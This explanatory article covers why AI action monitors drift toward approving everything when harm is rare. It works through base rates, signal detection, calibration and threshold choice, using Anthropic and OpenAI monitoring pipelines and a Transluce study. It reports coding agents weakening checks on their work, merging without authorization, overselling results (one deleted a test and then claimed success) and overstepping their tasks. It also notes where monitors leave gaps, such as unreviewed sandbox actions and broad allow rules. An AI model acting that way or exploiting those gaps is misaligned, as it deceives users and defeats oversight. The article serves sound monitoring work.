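# AI monitors that drift toward approving everything when harmful actions are rare

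## What a monitor does and what default approval means

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and contact other computers to finish a task. An AI monitor is a model or classifier that judges another AI system's actions and approves, flags or blocks them. Companies install monitors because people cannot keep up with agents. Claude Code, for example, is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that a developer who approves the agent's commands by hand makes dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

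Default approval is the state in which a monitor approves nearly everything, including harmful actions it could have told apart from harmless ones. When harmful actions are very rare, a monitor that approves everything is still right almost every time.

### One action on its way through the pipeline

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates what such a monitor should stop with a case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, but the user may have meant only the copies on one laptop.

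The delete command is first checked against fixed rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first matching step in the decision order determines the outcome, with some exceptions for especially sensitive actions. File reads and edits inside the project folder are mostly approved at this point without a model judging them. The delete command matches no rule, so it goes to the classifier, where a fast filter, instructed to err toward blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer. If the filter allows the command, it runs. If the filter flags it, a second check reviews the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. If the second check confirms the block, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person is again asked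 to approve actions.

The order of these stages has a consequence for missed harm. The second check runs only on actions that the filter has flagged, so it can turn a block into an approval but never an approval into a block. The human reviewer comes last and sees only what the earlier stages held back. A harmful action that slips past the rules or the filter therefore has no later stage in which anyone could stop it. Anthropic's own measurements show the effect. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of actions in ordinary traffic and let through 6.6% of a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With the second check added, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (The set held only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9% to 30%.)

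Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and only actions that would go outside the sandbox need approval. With a setting called Auto-review, a separate agent reviews these requests. According to OpenAI's documentation, after a denial the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative count from use inside the company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped for a person after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

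### A million actions a day

Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions a day and that 100 of them are harmful. To keep the arithmetic simple, every action goes to the monitor, and an alarm means that the monitor either flags or blocks. On a typical day the monitor produces these counts:

| | Alarm | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

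The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 0.01%. The class imbalance is the large difference in number between the two rows. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that raise an alarm, here 90%, and the miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that raise an alarm, here 1%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as monitors, scores them on both miss rate and false alarm rate, because a monitor can lower either one by letting the other rise. Precision is the share of alarms that are about harmful actions. It is below 1% here, because 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions is about 10,000 false alarms, compared with 90 correct ones.

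These rates are realistic. The reviewer tested by Trębacz and colleagues caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of an agent overstepping and rejected about 1% of real requests.

This monitor's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are correct, is 99.00%. A single line of code that approves everything would be right about all 999,900 harmless actions and wrong about all 100 harmful ones, so its accuracy would be 99.99%. Replacing the monitor with that line would raise accuracy by almost one percentage point, even though the company would no longer catch any harmful actions.

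The approval rate is no better as a guide, since a perfect monitor would also approve 99.99% of the actions in this example. In the OpenAI count, 99.93% of actions went ahead. That rate alone is no reason for alarm or reassurance, because at the same proportions a million actions would bring 700 denials, which could include all 100 harmful actions or none of them. Finding out how many harmful actions the monitor caught requires cases whose true status is known.

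### Sensitivity and criterion

A monitor can miss harm because it cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones, or because it requires too much evidence before it raises an alarm. Signal detection theory measures these separately. Sensitivity is how well the monitor tells the two kinds of action apart. The criterion is how much evidence it requires before raising an alarm, and for a monitor that produces scores, this corresponds to the score threshold above which it does so.

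In the simplest version of the theory every action produces some strength of evidence. Harmless actions form one bell curve along this scale and harmful actions form another, further to the right and overlapping the first. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from two observed rates:

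*d′* = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A positive *c* means reluctance to raise an alarm. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science omits the minus sign from the second formula, but its example of an observer who says yes too readily, at *c* = −1, requires it.) The same article shows why percent correct misleads even when both kinds of case are equally common. One participant in a memory test scores 84% and another 74%, but both have a *d′* of 2.0, which means they remember equally well and their scores differ because one says yes more often.

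For the example monitor, *d′* is 3.6 and *c* is 0.5. The first table keeps sensitivity fixed and raises the criterion.

| Criterion (*d′* = 3.6) | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10,000 | 99.00% |
| 1.3 | 30 | 1,000 | 99.90% |
| 1.9 | 54 | 100 | 99.98% |

The next one keeps the criterion fixed and lowers sensitivity, as might happen if the agents switched to tasks that the monitor is less able to evaluate.

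| Sensitivity (*c* = 0.5) | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 10 | 10,000 | 99.00% |
| 3.0 | 16 | 22,000 | 97.84% |
| 2.1 | 30 | 58,000 | 94.20% |

Both tables show 30 misses, but false alarms move in opposite directions. When the criterion rises, false alarms fall and accuracy climbs, so the measures that are easy to count improve even though the monitor detects fewer harmful actions. When sensitivity falls at a fixed criterion, false alarms multiply and somebody is likely to complain. If the operator keeps adjusting the criterion to hold false alarms at 10,000 a day, that warning disappears, and a drop in sensitivity to about 2.9 produces the same 30 misses.

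In default approval, the monitor has the evidence that an action is harmful and approves it anyway, so the problem is by definition its threshold for flagging actions. A weak monitor cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Lowering its threshold will mostly produce more false alarms, so it needs better information or a better model.

Changes to real monitors often shift both quantities. Anthropic's filter alone has a *d′* of about 2.9 and a criterion close to zero. The full pipeline has a *d′* of about 3.6 and a criterion of about 0.8. The second check made the system better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but the system missed more harmful actions because it also required more evidence before flagging one. These values are rough because they assume the bell curves and rest on the same 52 cases.

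Human approvers became more cautious in an experiment described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional approval prompt and 29 of 120 with the most informative version. Their approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. If each refusal counts as an alarm, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.2. The added information seems to have helped people judge the requests, and it also made them more willing to refuse.

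### Four explanations for a monitor that approves nearly everything

A high approval rate with some missed harm can have at least four causes, which call for different remedies but look the same from outside.

A high threshold for blocking can be justified. Alarms take time to handle, and an operator may reasonably accept more missed harmful actions in exchange for fewer alarms. Anthropic made this trade when it added a second check to its filter. At the rates it measured, the filter alone would wrongly block 85,000 of a million harmless actions, while the full pipeline would wrongly block 4,000. Whether the extra misses are worth it depends on what users would otherwise do. Anthropic calls the result a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise switch off all checks, and arguably a step backward for those who review every command with care.

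A bias toward approval can also be present from the start. When Anthropic examined its classifier's misses, it found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrote the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This bias is very close to default approval as defined above, but it was already present at the first measurement, so it did not result from drift.

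The third possibility is that a single reviewer changes over time. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these results compare different people at different points in a session rather than following one person over time. The published figures also give no false alarm rate for the testers, so they can't be used to distinguish lost attention from a growing readiness to click yes. Research on visual search points to the second explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso,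 Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's criterion shifted substantially, with no reliable change in their sensitivity.

Finally, the whole system can loosen gradually even if no single reviewer changes. Operators retrain the monitor on past approvals, raise its threshold after complaints and add exceptions. The exceptions are the easiest to count. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these users had rules broad enough to permit almost any command. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which in effect allows any program to run.

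Exceptions like these do not show up in the monitor's own statistics. Suppose they let 20 of the day's 100 harmful actions bypass the example monitor. It still catches 90% of the 80 that reach it, so its measured miss rate remains 10%, but the system as a whole now misses 28. Both companies have taken steps against this. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on. OpenAI's guide *Auto-review* advises users who face too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox with narrow permissions instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy requests. In its own set-up, OpenAI lets a user approve a type of action for the current session only, so the exception at least expires when the session ends.

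Only the change in a reviewer and the loosening of a system are strictly drift. A model with fixed weights does not tire, as the flat block rate in Anthropic's study illustrates, but its input can change. For example, if a user says not to publish code, auto mode's classifier gets that instruction from the conversation. Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, which leaves the same model with less information. Companies also replace the model. The classifier launched on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default. A study that measures a monitor once can reveal a built-in bias or a badly placed threshold, but showing drift takes at least two comparable measurements at different times.

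## Working out how rare harm is and what an alarm is worth

What an alarm is worth depends on precision, and precision depends on the base rate as much as on the monitor.

### Bayes' rule applied to alarms

In Anthropic's measurements, auto mode's full pipeline detected 83% of harmful actions and raised a false alarm on 0.4% of harmless ones. With the same million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, a monitor with these rates would raise 83 correct alarms and about 4,000 false ones (0.4% of 999,900). Its precision would therefore be 83 out of 4,083, or about 2%.

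Bayes' rule gives the same result for any monitor. With *b* for the base rate, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false alarm rate:

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

The top of the fraction is the share of all actions that are harmful and raise an alarm, and the bottom is the share that raise an alarm for any reason. The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the alarm, the odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by *D*/*F*, which is 0.83/0.004 or about 208, and brings them to roughly 1 to 48. The alarm is therefore strong evidence of harm, even though it is probably false.

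This monitor's accuracy is 99.6%, again lower than the 99.99% from approving everything.

For half of all alarms to be correct, false alarms must fall to 83 a day, the same as the number of correct ones. That requires a false alarm rate of about 0.008%, which is 48 times lower than the monitor's actual rate of 0.4%. Better detection would hardly help. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions but kept the same false alarm rate, 2.4% of its alarms would be correct.

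The next table keeps the monitor the same and changes only how common harm is.

| Base rate | Harmful actions caught per million | Total alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 12,260 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 4,826 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,083 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4,008 | 0.2% |

Precision measured on a test set where one case in a hundred is harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision in a stream where one in ten thousand is. Between the last two rows, harm becomes ten times rarer but the number of alarms falls by less than 2%, so an operator who watches only that number would not notice the difference.

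### The argument in intrusion detection

Researchers in computer security studied this problem long before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects break-ins, contrary to earlier belief. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore the base rate when they judge probabilities by intuition. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

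Axelsson then imagines a small computer network with about two dozen users. Each day it writes a million log records and has two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives only 66% precision. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%. The drop is small because precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate.

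A monitor can raise few enough alarms for someone to review even when most of them are false. If ten log records count as one event, the network produces 100,000 events a day, and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 false alarms. One security officer might get through them. But at most two alarms a day would be real, so precision is about 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that level. The evidence for this was indirect, drawn from studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, because no one had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

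Axelsson also calculated the probability that an action is harmless when no alarm sounds, which is close to 100% whatever the detection rate. In the million-action example, 17 of about 996,000 approved actions are harmful, so 99.998% of approvals are correct. If the monitor never raised an alarm, 99.99% would be correct. An operator therefore can't use the share of correct approvals to tell a working monitor from one in default approval.

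Axelsson's prediction that the base rate would fall over time may not carry over to AI agents. Axelsson expected faster computers to write more log records without attracting proportionally more intruders, but harmful agent actions come from the same agents that produce the harmless ones. If a company doubles its number of agents and changes nothing else, it should expect about twice as much harm and the same base rate. New models and new kinds of task could raise or lower the rate, so an operator has to keep measuring it.

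### Estimating the base rate from alarms

The raw share of actions that raise an alarm is a poor estimate of the base rate, since it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If the operator knows both error rates, a formula can correct for them. The alarm rate *A* is the sum of correct and false alarms:

*A* = *bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*

Solving for the base rate gives:

*b* = (*A* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

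Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way.

Suppose a language model reads whole coding sessions and flags 5% of them for misconduct. On sessions whose true status is known, it detects 80% of the misconduct and wrongly flags 2% of clean sessions. The corrected misconduct rate is (5 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 3.8%. If the false alarm rate were 1.5% or 2.5% instead, the answer would be 4.5% or 3.2%, so the estimate is accurate enough for most purposes.

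The formula works much less well when harm is rare. In the million-action example, subtracting the 0.4% false alarm rate from the 0.4083% alarm rate leaves only 0.0083 percentage points, from which the formula correctly recovers about 100 harmful actions. But if the actual false alarm rate were 0.39%, the same alarm rate would imply about 220 harmful actions, and at 0.41% it would imply minus 21.

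Few operators know their false alarm rate that precisely. An operator who tested the monitor on 10,000 harmless actions and counted 40 false alarms would measure a rate of 0.4%, but because of chance alone the true rate could still be between about 0.29% and 0.54%. The estimate of daily harm would then range from zero to about 1,400. To reduce the standard error of the false alarm rate to 0.001 percentage points, the operator would have to test the monitor on about 40 million harmless actions.

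*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that the method also requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the application at hand. A detection rate measured on crude, invented attacks may be too high for real ones, which would make the corrected base rate too low. The formula also fails when the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, because it then divides by zero and the alarms hold no information about how much harm there is. This happens with a monitor that approves everything, since both rates are zero.

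Checking alarms by hand lets the operator estimate the number of harmful actions without knowing the false alarm rate. If people examine all 4,083 alarms and confirm 83, the operator can divide 83 by the detection rate of 0.83 to get 100 harmful actions. A random sample of alarms also works. Reviewers who examined 400 would expect to confirm about eight, which implies roughly 100 harmful actions a day, with a plausible range of about 40 to 190. This is far narrower than the range from the uncorrected alarms. Both estimates assume that the reviewers judge correctly and that the detection rate is right.

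### Reviewing a sample of approved actions

The detection rate is the harder assumption to check. Planted test cases can measure it, but only for the kinds of harm somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, reviewers have to look at actions the monitor approved.

A simple random sample requires no assumptions about what harm looks like, but it takes a lot of reviewing when harm is rare. With 17 harmful actions among 996,000 approvals, reviewers would read about 59,000 approved actions for each harmful one they found. If they read 1,000, they would have a 98% chance of finding none.

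A sample of approvals that contains no harmful actions still puts an upper limit on the rate of missed harm. According to the rule of three, if an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is because an event with rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of never occurring in *n* trials, and this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no harmful actions in a sample of 1,000 approvals therefore rules out a rate above about 0.3% at that confidence level. With 996,000 approvals a day, this still allows almost 3,000 missed harmful actions a day. Finding none in a sample of 100,000 would lower the limit to about 30 a day.

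By the same rule, an operator would need about 36,000 harmless test actions with no false alarms to establish that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 0.0083%, as the 50% precision target requires. If the monitor raised no false alarms on only 1,000 harmless actions, its true rate could still be 36 times too high.

Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily where harm is likely. Suppose 10,000 of the day's approved actions delete files, publish something or use passwords. If reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 from this group and find no harm, they can limit their estimate of the missed harm in it to about 30 actions. Reaching the same limit for the whole stream would take 100,000 reviews. The smaller sample covers only this group, so some reviews should still go to the other actions. When reviewers find harm, they have to weight it by how heavily they sampled, so one harmful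 action found in a one-in-ten sample stands for about ten.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter at these rates. If a reviewer wrongly judges one harmless action in 1,000 to be harmful, the 59,000 reviews it takes to find one real miss will also produce about 59 false findings. A second person should therefore check every finding before it enters the estimate. If the reviewer overlooks half of the harm, the limit after a clean sample doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

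### When the monitor has found nothing

When a monitor has never raised a certain kind of alert, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of events that the monitor would detect. To limit the rate of events that happen, the operator must divide by the detection rate, which gives 3/(*nD*). Operators often skip this step and conclude that this kind of harm must be very rare because the monitor has checked millions of actions without raising an alert for it. The next table shows the corrected limit for ten million agent runs without an alert.

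| Detection rate for this kind of harm | Upper limit on its true rate | Average number of events this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 |
| 83% | 1 in 2.8 million | 3.6 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |

The last column equals 3/*D*, so it would be the same for a thousand runs or a billion. More monitoring lowers the limit on the rate, but not the number of events that may have gone unnoticed. If the detection rate is unknown and could be zero, there is no limit.

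Testing can set a minimum for the detection rate. If the monitor catches all 30 realistic planted cases in a test, the rule of three limits its miss rate to about 10%, so its detection rate is at least about 90%. The limit on the true rate then becomes 3.3/*n*, but the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be 90% because either limit could be wrong. The calculation also assumes events are independent. An agent with a persistent hidden goal might behave well for millions of runs and then misbehave in many runs at once, and no one could have estimated the likelihood of that from past runs.

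### Rates in real use

According to a March 2026 report by the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents had covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of these came from deliberate internal tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, in which a model deliberately pursues goals of its own.

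If each trajectory counts as one conversation, moderate alerts occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 conversations. The absence of top-level alerts is good evidence against frequent, blatant scheming, but weaker evidence about scheming that an agent tries to hide, because the monitor probably detects a smaller share of it. At a detection rate of 10%, the rule of three would allow an expected total of up to 30 cases over the five months.

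OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others. This would be a fair measure of the detection rate only if the employees' reports were a typical sample of misconduct, but employees are more likely to notice obvious cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. The number of reports matters too, since flagging all of 20 reported interactions would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 14%.

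OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Above them are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Alert counts from different layers, or from before and after a change of system, need not be comparable even if the monitored agents behave the same. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Simulated attacks can help estimate the detection rate, and audits can find harm that nobody thought to simulate.

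*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, found much higher rates in 8,600 real coding sessions. It used a language model to judge whole sessions for two kinds of misconduct. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by merging code into the main version without authorization. In overselling, the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. For example, one agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

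| Severe cases | Public sessions (SWE-chat) | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The 0.0% is rounded, so it means either no sessions or one. If there were none, the true rate among sessions like these could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200. Even so, it is less than a twentieth of the rate in the public sessions.

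The judge's errors could explain part of the public figure. If the judge detected 80% of severe evasion and wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions, the corrected rate would be 1.1% instead of 1.9%. There is some reason to doubt that it made so many false alarms, because it flagged at most one session in 3,671 in Transluce's own data. But the public sessions may have offered more opportunities for error. Many sessions contain no review process that an agent could evade, and Zhang found that a single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules. The true rate could also be higher than 1.9%, because Zhang designed the judge to avoid false alarms on severe cases and found that misconduct by omission was hard to spot.

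These are rates per session, but a monitor that judges single actions needs a rate per action. If sessions averaged 100 actions and each bad session contained one severe act, 1.9% of sessions would mean about 1 action in 5,000, twice the base rate in the million-action example. On the same assumptions, the rate in Transluce's own sessions would imply fewer than 1 in 75,000. Overselling complicates the conversion further because it occurs in what the agent tells the user, which is never part of the input to a monitor that checks only commands. One in 10,000 is reasonable for planning, but an operator should expect its own rate to differ by a factor of ten or more.

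### Why an alert count is not a harm count

The severe evasion rate in the public sessions is at least 190 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. This does not mean that OpenAI's agents behave 190 times better, because the two figures come from different agents and users and use different definitions of misconduct and different thresholds. Neither figure is a direct count of harm.

The 1,000 moderate alerts could correspond to very different amounts of real misconduct. Suppose 600 came from deliberate tests and half of the other 400 were false alarms, leaving 200 real cases. If the monitor detected half of all real cases, there were 400 in total, but if it detected 5%, there were 4,000. One incident can also set off several alerts, or an agent may repeat the same mistake in hundreds of sessions, so operators need to decide whether they are counting alerts, sessions or separate causes.

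Changes in the count are just as ambiguous. Alarms and confirmed cases both become fewer when the agents behave better, but also when the monitor's threshold for raising an alarm rises, as in the earlier example. Planted test cases can separate the two explanations, because the monitor's detection rate on them drops when the threshold rises and stays the same when the agents improve.

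## Calibrating scores and choosing a threshold

Many monitors give each action a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold. To choose well, the operator needs to know the probability of harm at each score. When harm is rare, that probability is often far lower than the score.

### Why balanced data inflates the scores

An ordinary sample of agent actions contains very few harmful examples. Learning algorithms that maximise accuracy on such data tend to classify everything as harmless. *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, by Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, describes the same tendency in problems such as fraud detection. A common remedy is undersampling, in which the developer keeps all the harmful examples and a random share of the harmless ones. This changes what the scores mean, whether or not it improves training.

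Take 1,001 actions that look alike to the monitor, one of them harmful. The true probability of harm is about 0.1%. If the developer keeps one harmless example in a thousand, the training set contains one harmful and one harmless action of this kind, so the monitor learns to give them a score of 0.5. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, studied this bias both analytically and in experiments. Let *β* be the share of harmless examples that the developer kept, *p* the true probability of harm and *s* the score. Bayes' rule gives:

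*s* = *p* / (*p* + *β*(1 − *p*))

Solving for *p* gives the correction, which is simplest in odds:

true odds = *β* × scored odds

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by *β* = 0.001 gives true odds of 0.009 to 1, or a probability of about 0.9%. The next table also shows a fully balanced training set, which requires a *β* of about 0.0001 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Score | True probability, *β* = 0.001 | True probability, *β* = 0.0001 |
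|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 50% |

In the last column, a score of 0.5 corresponds to the base rate, so an action with that score is no more suspicious than the average one. The scores also bunch together near 1. With *β* = 0.001, a monitor that rounds its scores to two decimals gives 1.00 to every action whose probability of harm is above about 17%.

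Balanced test data cause the same mistake. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 500 harmful and 500 harmless actions and finds that 90% of those scored 0.9 are harmful. The monitor is well calibrated on that test set, but in a stream with one harmful action in 10,000, fewer than one in a thousand actions with that score would be harmful. To convert the odds of harm at a given score from the test set to the stream, the developer multiplies them by the overall odds of harm in the stream and divides by the overall odds in the test set.

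A single correction factor is enough only if the developer discarded harmless examples at random and the harmful examples resemble real ones. If the developer kept the most suspicious-looking harmless actions, or wrote the harmful ones by hand, the size of the error may vary with the score. The developer can instead fit a new curve from scores to observed outcomes, using labelled actions from the live stream.

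One popular way to do this is Platt's scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the monitor's scores. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes the uncorrected predictions of models trained on undersampled data as severely biased, and also discusses the method's limits. In the formula above, the exact correction adds the logarithm of *β* to the log odds of the score, so a logistic regression can reproduce it if its input is the log odds, but can only approximate it if its input is the raw score. Isotonic calibration avoids this restriction because it can fit any rising curve. However, according to *Beta Calibration*, it tends to overfit smaller datasets, which is a risk for an operator with few confirmed cases of harm, even if the dataset contains many harmless actions.

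A monitor can be well calibrated without being useful. In the million-action example, 0.01% of actions are harmful, so a monitor that gave every action a score of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated. But its scores could not be used to separate harmful actions from harmless ones, because they would all be the same.

### What probability of harm justifies an alarm

Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed harmful action. If the monitor approves an action whose probability of harm is *p*, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, assuming that the alarm prevents the harm and that handling a correct alarm costs nothing. The alarm is cheaper when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to:

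*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false alarm costs $10 in review time and delay, and a missed harmful action costs $10,000. The threshold is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%.

With these costs, approving an action that looks doubtful can be right. If *β* is 0.001, a score of 0.3 corresponds to a true probability of harm of 0.04%. Approving the action has an expected cost of about $4, less than the $10 cost of an alarm. At a score of 0.9, approval has an expected cost of $89, so the monitor should raise an alarm even though the action is more than 99% likely to be harmless.

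A cut-off of 0.5 on the true probability is right only if the two errors cost the same. A monitor using it would approve an action with a 40% probability of harm, at an expected cost of $4,000, to avoid an alarm with an expected cost of $6. The next table applies different thresholds to the example monitor with a *d′* of 3.6, again assuming bell curves and a million actions a day.

| Alarm if probability of harm exceeds | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost per day |
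|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 | 7,300 | 99.27% | $193,000 |
| 1% | 30 | 1,000 | 99.90% | $310,000 |
| 10% | 56 | 90 | 99.985% | $561,000 |
| 50% | 78 | 7 | 99.992% | $780,000 |
| Never | 100 | 0 | 99.990% | $1,000,000 |

The 0.5 cut-off gives the highest accuracy but misses 78 of the 100 harmful actions, most of which the same monitor would catch at the cost-based threshold. A monitor can therefore approve by default even when its probabilities are correct. A less sensitive monitor, with a *d′* of 2.1, would catch fewer than one harmful action in 2,000 at the 0.5 cut-off, because the evidence is almost never strong enough to overcome starting odds of 1 to 9,999.

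A developer who corrects the scores or changes the training mix has to choose the threshold again. With *β* = 0.001, an uncorrected score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.1%, which happens to be the right threshold for the costs above. If the developer then corrects the scores, or retrains the monitor on the natural mix of actions, but leaves the threshold at 0.5, the number of misses rises from 12 to 78. In general, a threshold of 0.5 on undersampled scores treats a missed harmful action as 1/*β* times as costly as a false alarm, whether or not the developer intended that ratio.

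Costs also differ between actions. If a mistaken command could destroy a database worth $1 million, the threshold for that type of command falls to 0.001%. That threshold is a tenth of the base rate, so if harm is as common among these commands as in the whole stream, the monitor should raise an alarm on every one unless it has good evidence that the command is harmless.

The formula also assumes that an alarm prevents the harm, which depends on the reviewers. If they stop only a share *r* of the harmful actions that reach them, the formula should use *r* × C_miss instead of C_miss. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the threshold in the example rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. Fewer alarms are therefore worth raising when reviewers are inattentive. The number of alarms must also be small enough for reviewers to handle in the time they have.

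### Why the area under the ROC curve hides the problem

Developers often summarise a monitor's performance with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example monitor has an AUROC of 0.995, although fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

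The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Correcting for undersampling keeps that order, so it doesn't change the AUROC, and neither does changing the threshold. Every row of the cost table has an AUROC of 0.995, including the last, where the monitor never raises an alarm. *Handling Imbalanced Data* describes how the AUROC became the default metric in credit scoring, and warns that a model with a high AUROC can still do badly on expected cost if its probabilities are wrong.

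Even as a measure of ranking, AUROC gives equal weight to parts of the ROC curve that an operator will never use. For example, two monitors could each have an AUROC of 0.90. Monitor A ranks 10% of harmless actions above every harmful one, Monitor B ranks 10% of harmful actions below every harmless one, and neither makes any other mistakes. In the million-action stream, Monitor B can catch 90 harmful actions with no false alarms, while Monitor A has to raise about 100,000 false alarms before it catches any.

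A precision-recall curve shows the difference by plotting precision against the detection rate (also called recall). Monitor B has 100% precision up to a detection rate of 90%, while Monitor A never gets above about 0.1%. Interpreting the area under this curve (AUPRC) requires knowing the test set's base rate, which is roughly what guessing would score. An AUPRC of 0.5 is about what guessing would score if half the test cases are harmful, but it is excellent if only one in 10,000 is.

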